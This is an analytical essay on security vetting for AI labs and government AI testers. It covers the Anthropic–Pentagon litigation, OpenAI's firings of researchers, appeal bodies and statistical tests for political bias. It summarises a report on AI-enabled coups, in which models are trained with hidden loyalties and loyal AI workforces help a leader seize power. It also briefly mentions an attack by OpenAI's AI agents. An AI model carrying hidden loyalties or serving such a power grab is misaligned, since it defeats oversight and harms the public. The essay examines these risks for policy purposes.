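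*AI-Enabled Coups*, a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) for the research organisation Forethought, argues for the fourth step. Even dictators have needed soldiers, civil servants and workers to cooperate, which gave many people a chance to refuse. AI that could do their work would remove this limit. A leader might get an AI workforce loyal only to him, or someone might train a hidden loyalty into a model that others rely on. A few people might also keep the most powerful AI abilities for themselves. Davidson and his colleagues worry about company executives and military officers as well as heads of state.

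Their report is mainly about who controls AI, but it is relevant to vetting because the people who set training objectives could train a hidden loyalty into an AI, and the people who run tests could find it. If screening put allies in both jobs, it would remove the staff most likely to object.

A calculation with invented figures shows why the third and fourth steps are worse together. Suppose a leader gives an unlawful order that works only if everyone involved obeys, and each person decides independently. Suppose also that 10% of ordinary staff would refuse, compared with 2% of staff screened for loyalty.

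| People the order needs | Chance that nobody refuses, ordinary staff | Chance that nobody refuses, screened staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Practically zero | About 1 in 600 million |
| 100 | About 1 in 38,000 | 13% |
| 20 | 12% | 67% |

Screening hardly helps the leader when carrying out an order takes 1,000 people, because someone will almost certainly refuse anyway, but it makes success likely when the order takes only 20.

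In reality people influence each other, and one refusal may not stop an order. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but the army replaced him and sent the troops in. Two years later, a Soviet special forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament during a coup attempt, and the coup collapsed soon afterwards.

No government has replaced its soldiers and officials with AI on anything like this scale, so the fourth step remains a conjecture. AI could even lead to more refusals if developers trained models to reject unlawful orders, as Davidson and his colleagues recommend. They also want outsiders to audit models for hidden loyalties, and more than one institution to have access to the strongest systems.

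### Collin Burns and the federal testing centre

The closest evidence about government appointments comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small Commerce Department office that tests advanced models. In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run the center, but he left within days.

The department says it chose someone else. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, it selected Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term, while Burns was still going through onboarding. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports instead that the administration pushed Burns out after four days over his ties to Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon.

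Both accounts could be true. A preference for Fall doesn't explain why the department reopened its choice, and its officials must have known where Burns had worked when they picked him. But no named official has confirmed that Anthropic was the reason, and one appointment can't establish a pattern.

Fall resigned after about three months, and the centre has had no permanent director since. In November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. AP's sources were two former government officials who did not want to be named. The centre had also stopped publishing its findings on how safely models performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre.

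Supporters say closer ties could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the tech industry, though AP did not report that anyone had done so.

If the report is right, a president could influence the testers without replacing them. A tester who found a dangerous flaw in a favoured company's model would know that the White House might hear about it first and the public might never hear about it.

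### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic raises the same question about a company: did the government act because of a security risk, or because the company had defied it?

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), before the dispute Anthropic had passed an 18-month vetting process and received a Top Secret facility clearance, which lets a company support classified work. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

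On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke a law that could force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, publicly refused two days later. On 27 February Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced that military contractors could not do any business with Anthropic, and that the Pentagon would move to "a better and more patriotic service". He signed the formal designations on 3 March.

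The Pentagon argues that the military, not a supplier, should decide how to use a lawful tool. In a four-page memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic had insisted on limits beyond those in the law and wanted a role in approving operations. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December to call them in real time if it needed an exception. He also wrote that they had questioned Claude's use in active operations, and warned that the company might disable or alter the model during a war. A commander whose troops depend on a model has good reason to worry about losing it or having it changed.

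Anthropic said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for how AI could be used for surveillance. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. By then the government no longer disputed that Anthropic cannot reach or change a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. It argued instead that the company might secretly alter a future model. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic planned to, and concluded that the only reason specific to the company was a lack of "trust", which Michael's memo linked to Anthropic's public statements. She also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin cancelled the designation and barred the administration from enforcing the measures Anthropic had challenged (Ahmadi,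 2026, *Judge Says Pentagon Illegally Blacklisted Anthropic*).

Four weeks later, a divided D.C. Circuit panel upheld a second designation, which Hegseth had made under a different law.

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What the law covers | Sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Sabotage or manipulation by "any person" |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
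| Why the government acted | Largely to punish public criticism | Because of the contract dispute |
| When Anthropic should have had a chance to reply | Before the decision | Afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation and wider bans blocked | Exclusion from Pentagon work stands |

The rulings are compatible on the main legal point. The D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions but was applying a law that did not require a bad motive, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary and allowed under the contract.

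In practice, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, while other agencies may use the model. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the exclusion as still in force despite Lin's ruling. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and it was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

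The rulings conflict on why the government acted. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* says the majority found no link between the exclusion and the company's advocacy, partly because the Pentagon had kept negotiating after Anthropic published articles calling for limits on AI. Lin thought officials were willing to make a quiet deal after punishing the company in public. The rulings may differ partly because she was also judging Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors, which are much harder to explain as a contract dispute. But she also found that a formal designation of 3 March was retaliatory, so the two courts still disagree about why the same officials acted that day.

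The narrow exclusion does better than the wider bans under the test for political abuse. A military can reasonably avoid a supplier whose product may refuse some of its work, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose another. That reason doesn't explain why a housing finance agency had to stop using Claude. All the measures do badly on the second part of the test, because Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment before Michael had written his memo.

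The obvious comparison for the third part is OpenAI, which announced a Pentagon deal hours after the break with Anthropic. This would be good evidence of unequal treatment if OpenAI had kept the same limits as Anthropic. But Amodei reportedly told his staff that the deal's safeguards were "safety theater", so by his own account the two companies had not taken the same position.

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning also creates a problem for the remedy Davidson and his colleagues propose. The majority counted training a model to refuse certain tasks as manipulating it. A developer that trained its model to refuse orders it considered unlawful could therefore lose its Pentagon work if officials disagreed about the law. Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced restrictions officials disliked. The majority's supporters can reply that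 a private company shouldn't make the final decision about what is lawful in a war. Congress could reduce the conflict by setting the limits itself.

Officials again mixed security reasons with complaints about Anthropic's attitude in June, when the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models. Axios' *They screwed us* reports that the company upset officials by enlisting an outside expert they saw as a "radical Democrat". Officials also said Anthropic had dismissed a genuine warning about its safeguards, but a source close to the company denied this.

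Under NSPM-11, some of the same officials may soon help labs vet their staff. Michael and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, also serve on Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, according to AP.

### OpenAI's dismissals

Company heads can also select for loyalty through ordinary dismissals. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for mishandling sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. OpenAI said this included mishandling in work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. All three had recently posted about the dangers of AI. Korbak wrote in September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

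In an open letter, the researchers denied being the source of a news article about security concerns over OpenAI's latest model, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reports that they feared the company's statements about them had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. They also complained of "fear and unclear rules", according to AP.

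OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that the policies were clear and that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. They said OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and is "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith. In the statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they did not say what the further breach was.

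How someone handles confidential information is relevant to whether a lab can trust them, and criticising the company should not protect an employee who leaks. OpenAI also says it investigated before it acted. On the public evidence, its case meets the first two parts of the test better than the government's case against Anthropic does.

The third part is open. According to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026), OpenAI itself gave METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, six days' access to its offices to investigate an attack by its AI agents in July. OpenAI also says that many of its researchers work productively with such groups. It is therefore unclear what these three did differently, and whether an employee who had broken the same rules to help a business partner would have kept their job. OpenAI's disciplinary files could show this, but the company has fair privacy reasons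 for not publishing them.

An employee who thinks managers are ignoring a danger may be unable to tell an outside expert without breaking a confidentiality rule. This is a hard case for the idea that a trustworthy person both keeps the rules and reports breaches. A lab can avoid much of this conflict by saying in advance whom employees may tell and what they may share.

OpenAI also dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks in 2024, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. One was Aschenbrenner, who published his argument for strict vetting two months later. He was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had reportedly helped remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, before Altman returned. That alliance is a reason to ask about motive, but not evidence that Altman punished an opponent. Five dismissals are too few to show that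 OpenAI selects for loyalty.

### An elected president may choose his staff

The director of a federal testing centre works for an elected president, and Burns had no right to the job. An administration in a legal fight with Anthropic might reasonably object to a former Anthropic researcher leading the office that tests the company's models. If voters dislike the president's choices, they can elect someone else.

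The best reply is the Supreme Court's in *Branti v. Finkel*, that the answer depends on the work. A White House adviser on AI policy should share the president's aims, but a scientist who measures whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon should report the same result to any president. The centre's director sets priorities but is also responsible for the findings, so a president can fairly choose the director but should not be able to change the results.

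Lab employees are further from the president's authority because they don't work for him. He can refuse to share secrets with them or to buy their company's products, but his election did not give him the right to choose a private company's engineers. The objection succeeds for policy advisers and mostly for the director, but fails for the testers and lab staff.

### Former lab employees have conflicts of interest

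National Law Review puts Anthropic's reported valuation at more than $900 billion. A former employee may own very valuable shares, and the testing centre's findings could affect their price. Rival companies would have reason to doubt a director who owned such shares or whose friends had built the model under test. The same would apply to someone from OpenAI or Google.

The government already has ways to handle such conflicts. Federal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own investments, unless they sell those investments or get a waiver. Ethics rules also usually keep new officials out of specific matters involving an employer they left within the past year. Burns could have sold any shares he held and let a deputy handle Anthropic's models.

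That arrangement would keep the director out of much of the job, since Anthropic is one of the few companies whose models the centre most needs to test. But excluding everyone who had worked at a frontier lab would rule out many of the people who know how to test such models.

The best sign that a conflict of interest is the real reason for excluding someone is that the government applies the rule consistently. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, served as Trump's AI adviser with ethics waivers covering some of his investments. The administration could reasonably be stricter with the head of a testing office than with a policy adviser, but it would have to apply the same rule to a candidate from a company it liked. The conflict-of-interest objection justifies a rule for all former lab employees, but it is a weaker explanation of Burns's departure because the Commerce Department did not publicly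 cite a conflict.

### Unvetted staff may be the greater danger

If a spy copies a model's weights, nobody can get them back. Foreign governments have often stolen technology, whereas nobody has yet used AI vetting to install loyalists and seize power. On this view, delaying checks while officials design protections against abuse means accepting a known danger to avoid a speculative one.

This is a good argument for vetting people at the labs, but not for loyalty tests, because investigators can catch a spy by checking for undisclosed foreign contacts or unexplained money without asking about politics. Given the earlier selection calculation, someone who fears spies above all should want to leave out an irrelevant loyalty score.

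Protections against abuse also need not delay urgent action. A lab can suspend an engineer's access to the weights on the day a warning arrives, keep paying her, and hold the hearing later. A conflict remains when the only evidence comes from a source the government can't reveal. The lab may then have to keep her away from the weights without proving anything, and the fairest course is probably to give her other work.

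### Private firms may not behave like governments

Most of the history of vetting concerns governments, and AI labs differ from them in ways that should protect staff. A researcher rejected by one lab can join another, and a lab that drives out talented critics helps its competitors. Dismissed lab employees can often use ordinary employment law without facing the limits set by the *Egan* decision. Lab employees also speak more freely than the federal workers Jahoda and Cook interviewed in 1951. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket shows that in March, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, their employers' rival.

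These protections depend on the labs deciding separately. If one agency advised all of them, or they shared a list of people who had failed vetting, a rejected researcher might find no similar work anywhere. Private employers have also followed the government's lead without being legally required to, as hotels did with the Attorney General's list.

Anthropic's customers showed how this could happen now. More than 100 businesses contacted the company, worried about the government's measures, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. An executive who watched this would have a reason not to promote anyone officials disliked, even if no official had asked.

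This objection limits the argument more than the other three. It makes the history a poor guide to how a lab would vet its own staff if it had to compete for them. The history is more relevant if the government, or a body that all the labs used, made the vetting decisions.

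## Designing vetting that is hard to turn into a purge

No rules will stop a leader who controls every official involved and is willing to break the law, whether a lab, a government or a shared body vets the people who control AI. But well-designed vetting can force such a leader to involve more people, leave more records and move more slowly. The first step is to define the criteria, because investigators who don't know what is relevant will look at everything.

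### Criteria and investigators

Vetting criteria should be public and should describe things people do. The Lavender Scare targeted a kind of person, and Truman's "sympathetic association" criterion was too vague. At an AI lab, "copied model weights without approval" and "hid a job offer from a foreign government" would be good criteria, but "does not share our values" would not.

Vetting might lose little by dropping vague questions about loyalty. Jones's article on a recruitment site, *Security Clearance Denial Rates*, breaks down 486 cases from 2017 in which the Pentagon denied clearances to contractors' employees. Officials cited money in 378 cases and personal conduct in 102. Allegiance to the United States is not among the reasons listed. But the cases come from one programme over part of a year, and an adjudicator who doubted someone's loyalty may have cited foreign influence instead,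 a reason given in 33 cases.

Spies can learn from published criteria what to hide, a drawback the US government already accepts. The criteria also can't cover every risk. A general clause can cover the rest, provided that any official who uses it has to explain how the facts of the case relate to a risk and get a second official to agree.

A determined leader could still apply good criteria selectively. Most people who fill in a long questionnaire forget a foreign trip or an old address, so he only has to choose whose form to check. Investigators should therefore not work for the official who makes the appointment. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, received FBI reports on Oppenheimer's talks with his lawyers and later voted against restoring his clearance. Outside investigators have less reason to please the appointing official, though they take longer to understand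 a job and more people end up reading sensitive files.

Investigators' independence means little if the leader can dismiss their chief or send them names. One remedy is to log who asked for each case to be opened, when, and on what information, in a record that nobody can edit afterwards and an inspector can read. The leader could still telephone instead of writing, but an investigator would then have to refuse the request or falsify the log.

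### Written reasons

A judgment by Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2023), which hears complaints about the intelligence services, describes two people vetted by GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. GCHQ told one woman that it might withdraw her clearance for "poor financial decision making", and she could reply in writing. In June 2019 it refused a man a higher clearance without giving reasons. Unlike Dorothy Bailey, who at least knew the general accusation against her, he did not know what he had to respond to.

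Useful reasons for denying or revoking a clearance include the criterion, the conduct and roughly when the conduct happened. "No longer in the national interest", the reason Trump gave for 15 people at once, includes none of these.

Giving detailed reasons can compromise secrecy by revealing who supplied the information. In British appeals, the person usually gets a summary of the secret evidence. They may also get a special advocate, a lawyer who can represent them in the closed part of the hearing. One department estimated that a typical case of this kind cost about £25,000 in legal fees. That is expensive for one clerk, but most vetting cases are about debts or convictions and need no secret hearing.

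An agency acting in bad faith could classify its reason for a decision or invent a better one later. A reviewer with access to the classified material can check whether it supports the decision. The agency should also have to defend the reasons it gave at the time, and open a new case if it finds others. Under such a rule, the White House could not have relied on security letters it wrote days after banning three news outlets.

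### Appeals outside the agency

In 1997 Britain replaced Attlee's three advisers with the Security Vetting Appeals Panel. A judge and two lay members hear each case and send a recommendation to the head of the department. The person appealing can bring a friend for support but usually not a lawyer.

*Triennial Review of the Security Vetting Appeals Panel*, a government-commissioned review by Allan, covers the panel's first 82 cases. Belgium's Appeal Body is an administrative court with three judges. Its members come from the bodies that oversee the intelligence agencies, the police and data protection, according to D'Haese's parliamentary report, *Rapport d'activité 2024 du Comité permanent de contrôle des services de renseignement* (2025). The Belgian results come from the intelligence oversight committee, Comité R/I (2026), which runs the court's registry.

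| | Britain, 1998 to 2012 | Belgium, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases decided | 82 | 357 |
| Outcome | 22% for the appellant; 15% re-examined; 63% against | About 30% revised |
| Average time | 5 months to a hearing | About 4 months in all |
| Effect | Advice, almost always followed | A court's decision |

These percentages don't mean that a quarter of all refusals were wrong, since people with hopeless cases may not appeal. About half of the decisions in the Belgian figure also concerned "security advice" rather than clearances. Belgium now applies this check to port workers, among others. Still, both bodies disagreed with the officials often enough to make a right to appeal worthwhile.

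Some British officials wanted to abolish the panel. They told Allan that their own appeals processes were adequate, and that outsiders knew less about the work and might accept too much risk. Most departments disagreed, saying the panel guarded against groupthink and had uncovered important facts. Allan found no evidence that following the panel's recommendations had compromised security, although a successful spy would have left little evidence.

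The panel is also cheap. The *2019 Tailored Review of the Security Vetting Appeals Panel* (Baume, 2019) put its cost at about £76,000 a year, excluding what departments spend on their own cases. By then the average wait for a hearing had risen to seven and a half months. Baume reported unanimous support for the panel, but his list of people consulted includes officials, panel members and lawyers, and nobody who had appealed.

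A British minister can ignore the panel's advice. Baume defends this by arguing that a department should be responsible for the risk of employing someone. That works when the department has made an honest mistake, but a leader running a purge would reject the advice. The panel also has no basis in statute. A prime minister announced it in Parliament, so a later one could presumably abolish it the same way.

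How closely an appeal body examines a decision matters as much as the legal force of its rulings. According to the Security Vetting Appeals Panel's *The role and jurisdiction of the panel*, some have argued that the panel should question a decision only if it is perverse or rests on incomplete information. Appellants wanted the panel to decide for itself whether the refusal was right. Under the narrower approach, officials could refuse a political opponent on thin evidence as long as their decision was not absurd.

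Officials can also keep a case away from the appeal body:

- Britain's panel does not hear job candidates, so it would not have helped the journalist whom the BBC turned down. People who work for the intelligence agencies must use a tribunal that sits in private and hears one side without the other.
- Canada's former review body, SIRC, could make recommendations when someone lost a job, promotion or contract over a clearance. It could not hear complaints about the basic reliability check, so an official who refused someone at that stage avoided it.
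- An agency can simply not decide. Belgium has an answer to this, because its court also hears appeals over a failure to decide in time, according to Comité R/I's *Disputes that fall within the competence of the Appeal Body*. The American who waited a year for a clearance and then lost his job offer had no such remedy.

An agency can also keep files from an appeal body. Belgian agencies have 15 days to send a file to the court that hears appeals, but they face no penalty for being late. The court's registry sent 56 reminders in 2024, when people lodged 209 appeals, according to the Belgian Standing Intelligence Agencies Review Committee's *Activity Report 2024*. The agencies blamed a staff shortage. When the court decides it can wait no longer, it schedules the case without the agency's file, and its chairwoman told parliament that this works.

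Under a stricter rule, the appellant would win whenever the file is late, but then a clerk's delay could return a spy to work. Making the agency pay the person's salary until the file arrives would be safer. The court also needs enough staff, because a government that suddenly screens many more people can unintentionally overload it. Belgian appeals rose by 84% in 2025.

Someone who wins a case should also be able to rely on the result. The agency should need new facts to bring a second case, to prevent repeat trials like those under Truman.

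### Suspension and revocation

In 2025 many people lost their clearances by public announcement, before any review. Smaller departures from the rules are also common. In 2014 GAO found that parts of the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security applied the revocation rules differently, so that some employees had "different protections and processes", as ExecutiveGov reported. If everyone went through the same procedure, it would be easier to notice when one person was treated differently.

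An agency still has to be able to suspend a suspected leaker at once, on full pay. The suspension could last, say, 30 days before review by someone who did not order it.

Officials could abuse a suspension by renewing it repeatedly, which could leave someone waiting as long as Marcus Allen did. After a fixed period, the agency should have to bring a case, restore the person's access or, if the evidence is secret, give them other work. That means paying some people who turn out to be spies, which is acceptable for posts where mistakes are also likely.

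A president can get around all of these safeguards. If the procedure rests on an executive order, he can rewrite the order, and if it rests on a law, he can claim that the Constitution gives him the last word. A private lab can protect its procedure better, because its board can adopt a rule that the chief executive cannot waive, but the rule will last only as long as he doesn't control the board. Either leader could also remove someone by abolishing their job without touching their clearance.

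### Counting refusals, revocations and waivers

An agency should publish how many people it refused, suspended for more than a month, or removed, and how many applications it abandoned. It should also count waivers, to reveal favours to allies. It should report each category separately, unlike the Eisenhower administration, whose "security" totals combined different categories.

American law has required the president to send Congress an annual report on clearances. The *2014 Report on Security Clearance Determinations* had to cover cases that had lasted more than a year and explain the delays. According to Jones, the last edition to name agencies gave figures for fiscal year 2015. The CIA denied 8.5% of its initial cases that year, and the FBI denied 0.1%. The difference doesn't show that the FBI was more lenient, because the FBI drops some applicants earlier on suitability grounds and doesn't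 count them as denials.

The government redacted the denial figures in its report for fiscal year 2019 and has not released an edition since April 2020. The law requires it to send the figures to congressional committees but does not require it to publish them.

Even published figures may be wrong, so an inspector would need to check a sample of them against the files. GAO recently found that more than 60% of the clearance data it reviewed, from seven agencies, was unreliable. In one example Jones cites from the same audit, an intelligence agency reported deciding 839 Top Secret cases for contractors in a quarter when its records showed 142. In 2014, GAO found that most of the offices it examined could not readily say what had happened to employees who lost their clearances.

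Agencies have a fair reason to keep some figures secret, because exact numbers could reveal the size of a secret unit and a count of one could identify a person. They could publish ranges or combine several years, and give the exact figures to an inspector and to members of Congress from both parties. A leader could still evade this by relabelling revocations as resignations. A leader could also publish nothing, but outsiders would at least notice a missing report.

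### Auditing for political bias

Public totals don't show whether refusals fall more heavily on one party's supporters. To find out, suppose an inspector examines 200 people from each of two political groups. Officials refused 10 people in the first group (5%) and 24 in the second (12%). The inspector can test the gap of 7 percentage points in three steps:

1. Combine the groups. Officials refused 34 of 400 people, or 8.5%.
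2. Calculate how much the gap would typically vary by chance if everyone faced that same 8.5% risk. This is the standard error: √(0.085 × 0.915 × (1/200 + 1/200)) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points.
3. Divide the gap by the standard error. 7 ÷ 2.8 gives a z-score of about 2.5.

If politics made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about 1% of the time (p ≈ 0.01). The agency should have to explain the gap. But the result does not prove bias, and it does not mean there is only a 1% chance that the officials were fair.

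There may be an innocent explanation. Suppose 25 people in the first group and 60 in the second had serious unpaid debts, and officials refused 40% of the debtors in each group and nobody else. They would then have refused exactly 10 and 24 people while treating debtors in both groups alike.

The inspector should also audit the log of who opened each case, because debts turn up only when somebody looks for them. If investigators had searched the second group's finances more thoroughly, they would have found more debtors in it, and the comparison would hide the bias.

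A gap is also more likely to appear by chance when an inspector runs many audits. Across 50 fair offices, there is roughly a 45% chance that at least one would show a gap this large. An audit can also miss a real gap. If an office's true refusal rates were 5% and 12%, an audit of this size would fail to detect the difference about three times in ten, using the usual threshold of p below 0.05.

### The danger of recording people's politics

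To run this comparison, an inspector has to know which group each person belongs to. But a leader planning a purge would want a list that joins employees' names, politics and security files, so a list made for a fairness audit could become as dangerous as the RCMP's index of gay Canadians. In the United States, the Privacy Act also restricts the records agencies can keep of how people use their First Amendment rights, so such an audit would probably need its own legal authority.

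The agency does not need to hold the information. An outside auditor could match vetting decisions with voter registrations, as Spenkuch, Teso and Xu did with personnel files, then report only the totals and delete the matched file. This would not work in states that don't register voters by party, and registration is only a rough guide to what people believe. A leader can still look up public registrations, but he would not get them already matched to confidential files.

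Another method, randomised response, hides individual answers. Each person privately tosses a coin. On heads they state their group truthfully, and on tails they toss again and answer according to the result. About a quarter of the answers will be wrong, so nobody can be sure what any one person believes, but the auditor can still estimate the difference between the groups.

The protection makes the audit much weaker. In the example, the expected refusal rates among people who gave each answer would be 6.75% and 10.25%, which is half the true gap. The z-score would fall from 2.5 to about 1.3, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The auditor would need about 800 people in each group, instead of 200, to restore the original z-score. An agency with thousands of clearance cases could reach that number, but the team that controls a frontier model's weights is too small.

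### Reviewing each case in a small AI project

Suppose an AI project has 20 people from each group and the true refusal rates are again 5% and 12%. Officials would then refuse about one person from the first group and two from the second. Three refusals can't be split more evenly than that, so the result is no evidence that the groups are treated differently. Even if all three refusals fell in the same group, that would happen by chance 23% of the time. Officials would have to refuse five people from one group, a quarter of its members, and none from the other before an exact test gave a p-value below 0.05.

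A project this small therefore needs someone to review every refusal and revocation. The reviewer could read the file with the person's name and any sign of their politics removed, and decide before learning the first official's decision. If the two officials disagree, the case would go to the appeal body. Reviewing 40 people would take some time, but it would not require a new list of anyone's politics.

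The reviewer should also see the cases of people who kept their access, since a harsh decision may look reasonable until someone compares it with a lenient one. If the project has no similar case, several labs could give their adjudicators the same invented file, with half the copies adding that the person campaigned for the opposition. Many adjudicators can judge one file, so the test doesn't need many real cases. It can detect a general prejudice, but it won't reveal an order to remove a particular engineer.

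To find such an order, the reviewer has to read the log and question the people who opened the case. The reviewer should come from outside the project, because everyone inside it will recognise the engineer with a brother at a Chinese state laboratory, even if her name is not on the file.
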